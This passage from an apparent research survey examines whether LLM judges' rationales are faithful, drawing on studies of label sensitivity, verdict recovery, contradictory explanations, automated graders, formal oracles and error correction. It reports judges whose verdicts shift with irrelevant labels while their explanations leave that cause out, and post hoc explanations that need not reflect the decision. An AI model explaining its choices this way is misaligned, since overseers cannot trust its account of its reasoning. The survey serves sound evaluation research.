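One of its results also shows how kappa can be low when nearly every verdict is the same. On whether a headline started with an active verb, agreement was 99.80%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was only 0.523. Together, these figures imply that about 99.6% agreement was expected by chance.

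The paper's preferred measure is Gwet's AC1. With two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of verdicts with one of the labels. This estimate is close to zero when one label dominates, so AC1 was 0.996.

The paper dismisses the low kappa as a statistical artefact, but it may be informative. In an audit where almost everything passes, the rarer verdict is the one that matters. If all the verdicts came from one pool, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that a judge that gave the rarer verdict on one run repeated it on another only about half the time.

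### Changing the labels but not the text

Repeated runs can't expose a judge that reacts to the same irrelevant feature every time. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed the labels on pairs of summaries while keeping the text fixed. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should clearly win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one marked 94 as ties while the other marked 92.

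The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Hidden:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Shown:** the labels attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older summarising method.
- **Flipped:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Revealed later:** the judge first sees the flipped labels, then the original ones, and gives a new verdict.

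The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave a direct verdict with a short explanation.

| Judge | Hidden | Shown | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The judges split their choices almost evenly without labels, but changed many of their verdicts when the same summaries were labeled. When the researchers replaced flipped labels with the original ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

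It's less clear what the judges were responding to. If they simply favoured work attributed to a language model, flipping the labels should have pushed them towards summary 2, but they still preferred summary 1. The paper also describes this condition inconsistently, reporting almost no shift towards summary 2 in the main text but a strong one in an appendix. The results therefore show that the labels affected the verdicts, but not that the judges were responding to the labels' content.

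The labels may also matter only in close decisions. When both summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie at least 97.6% of the time. But the paper doesn't state which prompt produced that result, and judges asked for a direct verdict never declared a tie in the other tests.

Tapwal and colleagues then looked at explanations from cases where the labels had not changed the verdict. They measured the distance between the explanations with and without labels as:

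δ = (1 − cos) / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts, a measure of how close they are in meaning, and δ runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones. The paper reports average distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But a distance of 0.75 corresponds to a similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations about the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

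They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label that should have won or to a description of the other label. The scores were about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three. A score below 50% means explanations were more often closer to the other label, so the results are weak evidence that the judges adjusted their reasons to fit the labels.

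A more direct test would count how many explanations mention the label in cases where it changed the verdict. If a judge switched to summary 1 because of that summary's label but wrote only that summary 1 was clearer, its explanation would leave out a cause of the verdict, even if summary 1 really was clearer. Tapwal and colleagues don't report this count, although they cite earlier studies in which models relied on hints without mentioning them.

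### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tried to make judges less sensitive to labels. In their method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and quotes the passages that support them. It can't change these notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the total scores determine the verdict.

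They compared this with the direct verdict and with a prompt that listed the same four criteria but didn't fix the evidence. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Prompt | Ties, labels hidden | Ties, labels shown | Verdicts changed after the later reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Criteria listed | 71–84% | 8–22% | 76–82% |
| Evidence fixed first | 82–94% | 83–93% | 5–22% |

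Listing the criteria made the judges call most pairs a tie, as the human checkers had, but this stopped when labels were added. Fixing the evidence first kept the share of ties almost constant with or without labels. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, fixing the evidence first also limited the shift towards the longer summary to at most 2% of verdicts, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and 9% to 14% with listed criteria.

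A judge that always declared a tie would have done just as well on this test. Ties were usually the right answer, but a useful judge must also recognise when one summary is better. The paper also tests the judges on summaries of unequal quality, where they nearly always preferred the language model's summary to one from an older method. It doesn't break those results down by prompt, so it doesn't show whether the evidence-first judges could still tell good summaries from bad ones.

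The printed prompt also shows the labels while the judge writes its notes. Locking the notes stops a judge from revising its evidence to suit a preferred verdict, but the judge could still have chosen its quotations to suit the label.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals, didn't measure how much the results vary between random seeds, and tested only comparisons of summaries. They also acknowledge that their measures of explanations depend on the software that scores the text. They say resistance to irrelevant labels is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport how it chose between the texts.

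### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

In another test, called *verdict recovery*, a reader sees the rationale but not the item. If the reader can work out which verdict the judge gave, the rationale at least supports that verdict, though the rationale may still be false.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. The judges rated relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from a human annotator's. Annotators also read 390 of the judges' rationales, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the question or the answers, and tried to identify which answer the judge preferred. They could also choose a tie or "Can't tell".

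The annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales when the verdict was wrong and 85% when it was correct. The rationales supported wrong verdicts about as clearly as correct ones, so a reader who sees only the rationale can't use its clarity to decide whether to trust the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the annotators recovered the correct one from only 2% of the rationales, as expected, since a rationale that clearly supports one answer can't also support the other.

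The recovery rate is high partly because some rationales simply name the better answer. To see how much the rest of the text contributed, Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence containing words such as "better" or "equally" and had a language classifier infer the verdict. Among wrong verdicts, its recovery rate fell only from 64% to 59%, so the remaining text usually still indicated the judge's choice.

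A "wrong" verdict here is only one that disagrees with a label assigned by one annotator and reviewed by another person. In one example, the task was to describe the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred answer A for its detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B, and its rationale was that A listed general benefits of online software instead of features that set the tool apart. If that description of A is accurate, it's a good reason to prefer B. Some rationales for "wrong" verdicts may therefore be valid, and verdict recovery can't identify them.

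The judges in this study wrote their rationales before their verdicts, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice. On average, asking for a rationale made little difference to how well the verdicts matched the human labels. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to A, B and ties, it raised the score by 1.4 points when judges rated all five criteria at once and lowered it by 1.5 when they rated one at a time. The rationales may still have changed individual verdicts, improving some and making others worse.

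### Explanations from a second model

In some systems, the explanation can't have produced the decision because a different model writes the explanation afterwards. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter that decides whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. The filter reasons in its internal states (activations) instead of in words. If someone later asks for an explanation, a second model writes one from the conversation and those internal states.

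The second model learned to write explanations by imitating shortened rationales from the training data. It learned what an explanation for a given conversation should look like, so its explanations may not describe how the filter reached its decision.

Liu and colleagues used the model Qwen3.5-27B to score the explanations in two ways. For *label recovery*, the model predicted the label from an explanation, and the researchers compared this prediction with the reference label. For *acceptability*, it checked whether the explanation was broadly consistent with the conversation and gave enough support for a judgment. The table gives label recovery as an F1 score and acceptability as the share of explanations that passed, for filters with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

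| What the second model received | 3B: label recovery | 3B: acceptable | 8B: label recovery | 8B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 84 | 86% | 84 | 88% |
| Internal states only | 81 | 38% | 82 | 59% |
| Conversation only (one model for both filters) | 82 | 84% | 82 | 84% |

Without the conversation, the second model often misdescribed what the user or the chatbot had written. Acceptability fell by 48 points for the smaller filter and 29 for the larger one. Label recovery fell by only about 2 points for each, so measuring it alone would not have revealed most of the drop in acceptability.

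Label recovery may have stayed high partly because Qwen3.5-27B could also see the conversation. It was instructed to rely mainly on the explanation, but it could have worked out the label from the conversation. The annotators in PRIMEAPE couldn't do this, so theirs is the cleaner test.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to faithfulness. A model with no access to the filter's internal states still wrote acceptable explanations 84% of the time. Access to those states raised the figure by only 3 or 4 points. An evaluator can therefore accept an explanation from a model that had no information about how the filter made its decision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations aren't necessarily faithful.

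They also give an example of an explanation that supports a wrong label. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but the filter labelled the reply unharmful. The second model's explanation supported that label with the false claim that the reply gave factual information with no negative implications.

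### Rationales that contradict their verdicts

Sometimes a rationale doesn't fit its own verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether a program met its requirements, then explained why. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation was consistent with its answer, without judging the code.

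| Judge | Contradictions | "No", but the rationale defends the code | "Yes", but the rationale finds fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The fifth model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a more even split. Jin and Chen report counts instead of rates, but each model judged more than 1,400 programs under each of two prompts that asked for explanations. If every verdict came with an explanation, about 2% of GPT-4o's explanations and 5% to 6% of Mistral's contradicted the verdict. The true rates may be higher, because one prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no".

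A contradiction between the rationale and the verdict is the only case in which the text alone is good evidence that the stated reasons didn't produce the verdict. The rationale may still be more accurate than the verdict. A model that has already answered "yes" might find the bug only when it starts to explain, and a system that records only the label would then discard a correct finding. Jin and Chen didn't measure how often this happened.

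When models correctly rejected a program, their explanations named the recorded type of bug 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. This probably understates how often the models found the flaw. In one example, a program counts the digits of a number but stops its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identified that condition, but it counted as a mismatch because the model called the bug "missing logic" and the bug was recorded as a wrong value.

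The clearest sign that unstated factors influence a judge's verdict came from changing the prompt. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o only for a verdict, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of coding tasks. It rejected 59% when they also asked for an explanation, and 73% when they asked for both an explanation and a corrected program. The explanation came after the verdict, so its text can't have caused the extra rejections. For at least 32% of these programs, GPT-4o's verdict depended on whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Yet the reasons the five models gave for rejecting correct code were mostly about the program or its requirements, and nearly half of those reasons claimed a logic error that didn't exist.

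## Who scores the explanations, and can that scorer be trusted?

In most studies, another language model reads each rationale and decides whether it names the real flaw. GPT-5 did this for Lu and colleagues' vulnerability tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it for two other Gemini models in *Solver to System*, where a human expert rechecked only 20 cases. But a scorer is also a judge, so it can miss the same things as the judge it scores. A third model added to check the scorer could have the same problem.

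Adding scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two scorers misjudges 10% of rationales. If their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same rationale only 1% of the time, and their disagreements reveal most of the errors. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could both misjudge the same 10% and never disagree. In the notebook problem, any scorer that also takes the £6 off each notebook will accept the judge's false complaint about the discount.

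This regress stops only if something other than a model's opinion determines the score. The table compares four options. A formal oracle is a program that calculates the right answer from exact rules.

| What settles the score | What it costs | What it can cover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Hours of skilled reading | Almost any kind of work | Experts disagree or read too quickly |
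| A recorded flaw | Planting or documenting each error | Items with a known error | The judge may find a different real flaw |
| An executable check | Writing a check for each task | Code, and text in a fixed format | A step can have the right form but false content |
| A formal oracle | A complete formal model of the task | Small worlds with exact rules | Something has to translate the explanation into the model's terms |

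Recorded flaws remove the need for a scoring model only when the judge answers in a fixed form, as in RankJudge.

### An exam committee and an automated grader

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated grader with experts. Three models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read a case and draft a judgment. Most of the marks are for the rationale, because the ruling matters much less than whether the right legal provisions support it.

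The official exam committee marked the three scripts. GPT-4o also marked them, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Script written by | Total out of 100, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions out of 30, committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Language out of 10, committee | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
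| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three scripts, while GPT-4o's marks would have passed them all. Their marks were close for language, at least for the stronger scripts, but far apart for substance. GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude's script, which the committee found had reached a formally correct ruling through flawed reasoning, partly by citing articles that don't exist.

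GPT-4o marks more generously than the committee, and no simple adjustment, such as subtracting a fixed amount, would recover the committee's marks. GPT-4o's marks differ by only 5 points where the committee's differ by 29, and it ranks the scripts in a different order.

Three scripts and one older grader can't show how large the gap is for current models. The study also gives reason for caution about human scorers, because the judgments initially seemed legally sound to the committee, which found the problems only on closer reading.

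### Checks that a program can run

A model can also write a check for a computer to run, instead of scoring the work itself. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of software testing and found that the model wrote such a check in 65 of them and acted as the judge in 16. The check may be wrong, but a person can inspect it once, and it then applies the same test to every item.

Ordinary prose can't be executed like code, so in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write each reasoning step as a named operation with inputs and outputs, in a format that resembles Python. One task was to calculate medical scores by applying a list of rules to a patient's notes. The model lists the rules, then extracts the relevant data and evaluates each rule in turn. If it lists five rules but evaluates only four, a program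 can detect the mismatch by counting.

In the paper's main example, the reasoning uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another rule and doesn't check the units for a third, yet reaches the right answer. Counting the steps reveals the skipped rule but not the wrong measurement, because the step that uses it is present and has the right form.

On the rule-based task, 14% of responses failed the check because they had the wrong number of evaluation steps. Only 21% of those responses had the right answer, compared with 47% of the responses that passed. About 7% of the right answers therefore came from reasoning that failed the check. Most of the responses that passed still had the wrong answer, so the check is much better at finding bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning.

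Checks can also be too strict. On tasks that used formulas, an arithmetic check rejected 49% of responses, but the rejected responses had correct answers about as often as the others. The check required exact equality, while the answer key allowed a margin of error.

Leng and colleagues wrote these checks by hand for each task. As an alternative, they used a statistical model to learn which sequences of steps were typical. On the formula tasks, the third of responses with the most typical sequences was 97% accurate, compared with 72% for the least typical third. But on the rule-based task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical responses were less accurate than its atypical ones (32% compared with 46%), although that difference could be due to chance. An unusual sequence may therefore be a reason to check a response, even though it isn't itself an error.

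A judge could write its rationales with one step for each line of a proof. A program could then confirm that the judge had commented on every line, but not that the comments were true.

### Exact answers from a formal model

Checking the content as well requires knowing the true answers. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) calculated these answers to test language models that explain another program's decisions, such as its moves across a slippery grid. They described each environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state.

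A tool called a model checker then calculates two quantities for every reachable state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from *s*

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the same probability if the program takes action *a* first

The explanation "the program moved right because that was the best move" is true only if no other action has a higher *Q*. If *V*(*s*) is 0, the program has reached a dead end.

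Gross and Spieker tested models on the facts that explanations rely on, such as which action is best or which of two states is safer, but didn't score written explanations. On questions chosen to be difficult, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and the tiny Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. A model must be able to identify the best action to explain reliably why a program chose it, but that ability doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

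The answer key is exact, but some of the scores are based on very few questions. In four of the seven environments, random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 on questions about which of two states was safer or more promising. Such a score would be almost impossible over 20 questions, so there must have been far fewer. The method also requires a complete formal model, which is practical for a river-crossing puzzle but not for a legal judgment or a research paper.

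### True reasons that don't help

Written rules can also provide exact answers if a program can apply them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses such rules to compare language-model judges with an exact oracle on explanations of why a rule system refused a request.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the US has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was that the family's assets were too high. That is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

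Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if changing only the facts it cites, without changing the request itself, could reverse the decision. When several independent reasons each justify the refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. The family was refused for two reasons, its assets and its home, so an explanation must cite both to pass. The oracle can check this exactly because it calculates every reason from the rules.

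The study collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models across seven rule systems, which covered software permissions, food assistance, public housing and student aid. For refusals with more than one reason, 17,859 explanations fully stated a true reason, but acting on 37% of them would still have left the person refused.

Three models then judged 2,800 of the explanations, rating each from 1 to 5 on three questions:

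- Are the reasons true of this case under the rules?
- If the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and nothing else, would the request be allowed?
- How good is the explanation overall?

Arunkumar V compared the ratings with the oracle using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two valid explanations get ratings of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones get 4 and 2. Of the four pairs, the judge orders three correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every valid explanation above every invalid one gives 1. Only the order matters, so a judge that raises every rating by the same amount has the same AUROC.

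| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for truth | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on it work?" | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A judge could answer the truth question perfectly and still fail to identify the explanations that help. The housing explanation, for example, deserves a high rating for truth but isn't recourse-valid. Across explanations from all 20 models, even an exact check of whether an explanation included a reason that applied had an AUROC of only 0.49. The low scores for the truth question therefore don't show that judges can't recognise a true reason.

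The judges may have answered that question badly too, since their ratings barely matched the exact check, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. Some mismatch is expected, though, because the exact check looked for one reason that applied, while the judges had to consider every reason given.

The question put to a scorer should test the property that the score is supposed to measure. In the notebook problem, if the scorer is asked whether a rationale is true, it could accept the complaint about missing pound signs, because they are missing. A better question is whether fixing only what the rationale names would make the solution correct. The complaint about pound signs fails this test because adding them would still leave Maya with £6, whereas correcting line 3 and the step that depends on it gives the correct £8.

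That wording would need testing, since the study covers refused requests rather than verdicts on solutions. It would also be too strict for a solution with two errors, because a judge that names one of them has given a valid reason to reject the solution, even though fixing that error alone wouldn't make the solution correct.

A well-worded question isn't enough if the judge can't answer it. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67 on the same outcome question, and this was detectable only with the oracle. The other questions in the prompt can also affect a judge's ratings. When GPT-6 Luna rated overall quality in a separate prompt, its AUROC on a sample of 700 explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so the outcome question had probably helped it rate quality.

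Recourse validity is a lenient standard because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it doesn't suggest. When three of the models told people what to change, following the advice in their recourse-valid explanations worked only 59% to 64% of the time.

Even this study uses a language model for part of the scoring: Qwen3-14B lists the facts that each explanation cites, and the oracle works from that list. The author labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same result on 95% of them. In eight of the nine disagreements, the explanation counted as valid under the model's list but not under the author's. The scoring therefore still depends on a model that needs checking, but the oracle leaves that model with a narrower task that is easier to check.

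### Testing a scorer without an answer key

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm for cases where there are no expert labels, recorded flaws or formal rules to check a scorer against. The algorithm challenges the scorer repeatedly to see whether it understands the task. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they know a secret without revealing it.

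The algorithm assumes that the correct label depends only on a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. For each item, a round works like this:

1. The evaluator offers another item that it considers similar, with a label. It can't change either one afterwards.
2. A verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One compares the parts of the two items to see whether they meet the same individual criteria. The other checks whether the rubric gives the same list of answers for both items as a whole.
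3. If the evaluator passes, a new round begins. If it fails, the test for that item ends.

An evaluator that understands the task should pass either challenge. One that doesn't may be able to prepare for one of them, but it has to commit to an item before it knows which challenge it will face. According to de Wynter's proof, it has a 1/4 chance of passing a round, so its chance of passing *r* rounds is (1/4)^*r*, or 1 in 64 for three rounds.

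This bound appears too low. The proof seems to count only the cases in which the evaluator faces the challenge it didn't prepare for and passes by luck. The evaluator would also pass whenever it faces the challenge it prepared for, which happens half the time. Its chance of passing would then be at least 1/2 in each round and at least 1/8 over three rounds, and it would take at least six rounds to bring that down to 1/64.

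The bound also requires two possible labels, a rubric that captures everything relevant, and independent rounds. A model that misreads a criterion will probably misread it every time, so repeating the test may add little. The verifier must also apply the criteria correctly. In an experiment on chatbot answers in West Frisian, GPT-4.1 was both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

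In that experiment, GPT-4.1 passed the challenges on about 87% of items when it knew the rubric and on about 1% when it didn't. Its accuracy was 76% with the rubric and 52% without it, so the test distinguished the two situations. But in another experiment, a decision tree, which is a simple classifier, passed the challenges on every item and still labelled only 62% correctly. De Wynter acknowledges that a high pass rate doesn't make an evaluator infallible and that a bad rubric can create misplaced confidence.

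### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

An imperfect scorer can still be used if its error rates are known. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people label a sample of items, measure how often the model gets them wrong, and use those error rates to adjust its overall score. They apply this to the accuracy of answers, but the same algebra works for explanation recovery.

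Let θ be the true share of good rationales, *q*₁ the share of good rationales that the scorer accepts, and *q*₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a scorer reads 500 rationales from correct verdicts and accepts 350 of them, so the observed explanation recovery is 70%. The human labels show that it misses 12% of good rationales and accepts 5% of bad ones, so *q*₁ is 0.88 and *q*₀ is 0.95. Then:

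θ = (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.83 ≈ 0.78

The true rate is therefore about 78%, or roughly 392 good rationales out of 500. The scorer would accept about 345 of those and about 5 of the 108 bad ones, which gives the 350 acceptances observed.

A lenient scorer could report the same 70% for a much worse judge. If the scorer rejected only 5% of good rationales but accepted 40% of bad ones, the judge's true rate of good rationales would be (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 55%.

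The error rates are estimates too. If they came from 100 good and 100 bad rationales, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 71% to 87%. More than half of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the scorer marks good rationales as bad, so labelling more good ones would narrow the interval most.

The correction fails when a scorer accepts good and bad rationales at nearly the same rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also mislead when people apply error rates measured on one model's answers to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that Gemma 4 31B graded Qwen 2.5's biology answers much better than Gemma 3's, with denominators of 0.53 and 0.18 respectively. On these questions, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

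The corrected 78% therefore applies only to the judge whose rationales people labelled. If another judge writes more persuasive rationales, the scorer may accept more than 5% of the bad ones, and correcting that judge's score would require new human labels.

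## What do the three measures show when taken together?

A judge can do well on accuracy, explanation recovery or transformation consistency and still fail the other two, so it helps to measure all three on the same judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* does this for seven judges that compare pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. It reports each judge's results under eight conditions:

| Condition | What the judge has to do |
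|---|---|
| Factual sensitivity | Reject an answer with an invented fact |
| Logical sensitivity | Reject an answer that reverses a logical relation, such as cause and effect |
| Overclaim | Reject an answer that turns a hedged statement into an absolute one |
| Omission | Reject an answer that leaves out an essential condition, such as who shouldn't take a drug |
| Style | Choose the sound answer in both a plain and a polished version |
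| Length | Choose the sound answer even after the flawed one doubles in length |
| Position | Choose the sound answer in both orders |
| Rationale quality | Name the planted error after a correct verdict |

The first four conditions are label accuracy for different kinds of error, the next three are strict consistency, and the last is explanation recovery.

### Planted errors and two hard subsets

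The researchers used 2,092 questions on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded short reference answers into explanations, then wrote a version of each answer with one planted error, giving 523 errors of each type. In a separate call, GPT-4o rated how subtle each error was, and it rewrote the obvious ones up to three times.

Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions. The scoring model accepted 622 of 700 rationales sampled from correct verdicts (100 per judge), an explanation recovery rate of about 89%. The format probably helped, because the flawed answer often closely resembles the sound one. RankJudge's design avoids this shortcut.

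Because such high scores hide differences between judges, the researchers also used two harder subsets. Hard-Empirical contains the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. This selection is circular because the judges' own mistakes determine which items they face. GPT-4o-mini was right on 67% of factual errors in the full set but only 12.5% in this subset, largely because its mistakes had put those items there. Adding an eighth, weaker judge would bring in items that the other seven had answered correctly, raising their scores even though they hadn't improved.

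Hard-Constructed avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to make about 288 items harder by adding a minor flaw to the better answer and some true statements to the worse one, and succeeded with 139. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the judges, which could have given it an advantage, but it ranked only third on this subset. A bigger concern is that a flaw in the better answer makes the reference label more debatable.

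### Good explanations for a few correct verdicts

These are the results on Hard-Empirical for four of the conditions, with 95% confidence intervals for rationale quality:

| Judge | Factual | Omission | Position | Rationale quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 59.2% | 86.0% | 85.7% (57–100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 91.7% (75–100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 56.4% | 63.4% | 44.4% (11–78%) |
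| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 61.5% | 62.3% | 83.3% (50–100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 46.2% (23–77%) |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 64.1% | 25.2% | 66.7% (33–100%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 62.8% | 14.8% | 75.0% (25–100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did about equally well on factual errors and position, but Pro scored almost twice as high on rationale quality. That gap is weak evidence because the percentages and intervals fit counts of 4 out of 9 rationales for Flash and 5 out of 6 for Pro. If the two judges were equally good at explaining their verdicts, a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time.

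GPT-4o-mini named the planted error after 75.0% of its correct verdicts, but it was right on only about 27% of the items. Its supported-correct rate was therefore 20.3%, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are accuracy multiplied by rationale quality, not counts of items, and GPT-4o-mini's 75.0% seems to come from four rationales. If rationale quality is set to the ends of its intervals, the supported-correct rate ranges from about 7% to 27% for GPT-4o-mini and from 51% to 90% for Sonnet 4.5. The ranges don't overlap, so Sonnet's lead is probably real, although the circular subset exaggerates it.

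### Accurate judges that miss omissions

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge noticed a missing condition.

| Judge | Hard-Constructed, overall | Hard-Constructed, omission | Full set, omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 36.7% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 38.3% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 38.3% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 33.3% | 93% |
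| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.7% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 51.7% | 95% |

On Hard-Constructed, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and omission scores was −0.33. But this subset has only 30 omissions, and random guessing would score 50% on them. The two apparent leaders, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, may have been guessing. The other five scored below 50%, perhaps because they penalized the flaw that Gemini added to the better answer.

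The full set is more convincing because it has 523 omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy there but the lowest score on omissions, nine points below GPT-4o-mini. Guessing can't explain scores this high. A strong judge may sometimes decide that the missing condition doesn't matter, but the paper doesn't test this.

The scores also depend on which model planted the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new errors for 200 of the questions, scores fell by an average of 17.8 points, even though GPT-4o had rated them about as subtle as the original errors. The judges' ranking stayed much the same on factual errors, logical errors and position, but not on omissions.

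### When someone tries to mislead the judge

The researchers also compared results on JudgeBench, the set of right and wrong answers described earlier, with results on JudgeBench-Pro, which adds content designed to trigger judges' biases. Average scores across position and rough measures of factual and logical sensitivity were lower on JudgeBench-Pro by 10.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

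Claude Haiku 4.5's position score fell from 66.4% on JudgeBench to 15.6% on JudgeBench-Pro. A judge has to be right in both orders, so independent coin flips would score 25%. Haiku and three other judges scored below that, so the added content must have drawn them to the wrong answer. JudgeBench-Pro has 1,178 pairs and JudgeBench has 350, so differences between the questions may account for part of the drops. The paper doesn't compare rationale quality across the two benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the remaining correct verdicts had good reasons.

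All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may score quite differently on the three measures. The differences between measures are more likely to hold for those models than any judge's scores are.

### How far to trust the rationale scores

Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each rationale named the planted error. One person checked 120 of its 700 decisions and agreed with 110, which gives a kappa of 0.826. The person could see Claude's decisions, which may have raised the agreement.

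In all ten disagreements, Claude rejected a rationale that the person accepted. The paper concludes that its figures for rationale quality are a lower bound, but they could be too high, because the person checked all 78 rejections and only 42 of the 622 acceptances. Finding no mistakes among those 42 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% for acceptances. At that rate, Claude would have accepted more than 40 bad rationales, compared with the 10 good ones it rejected.

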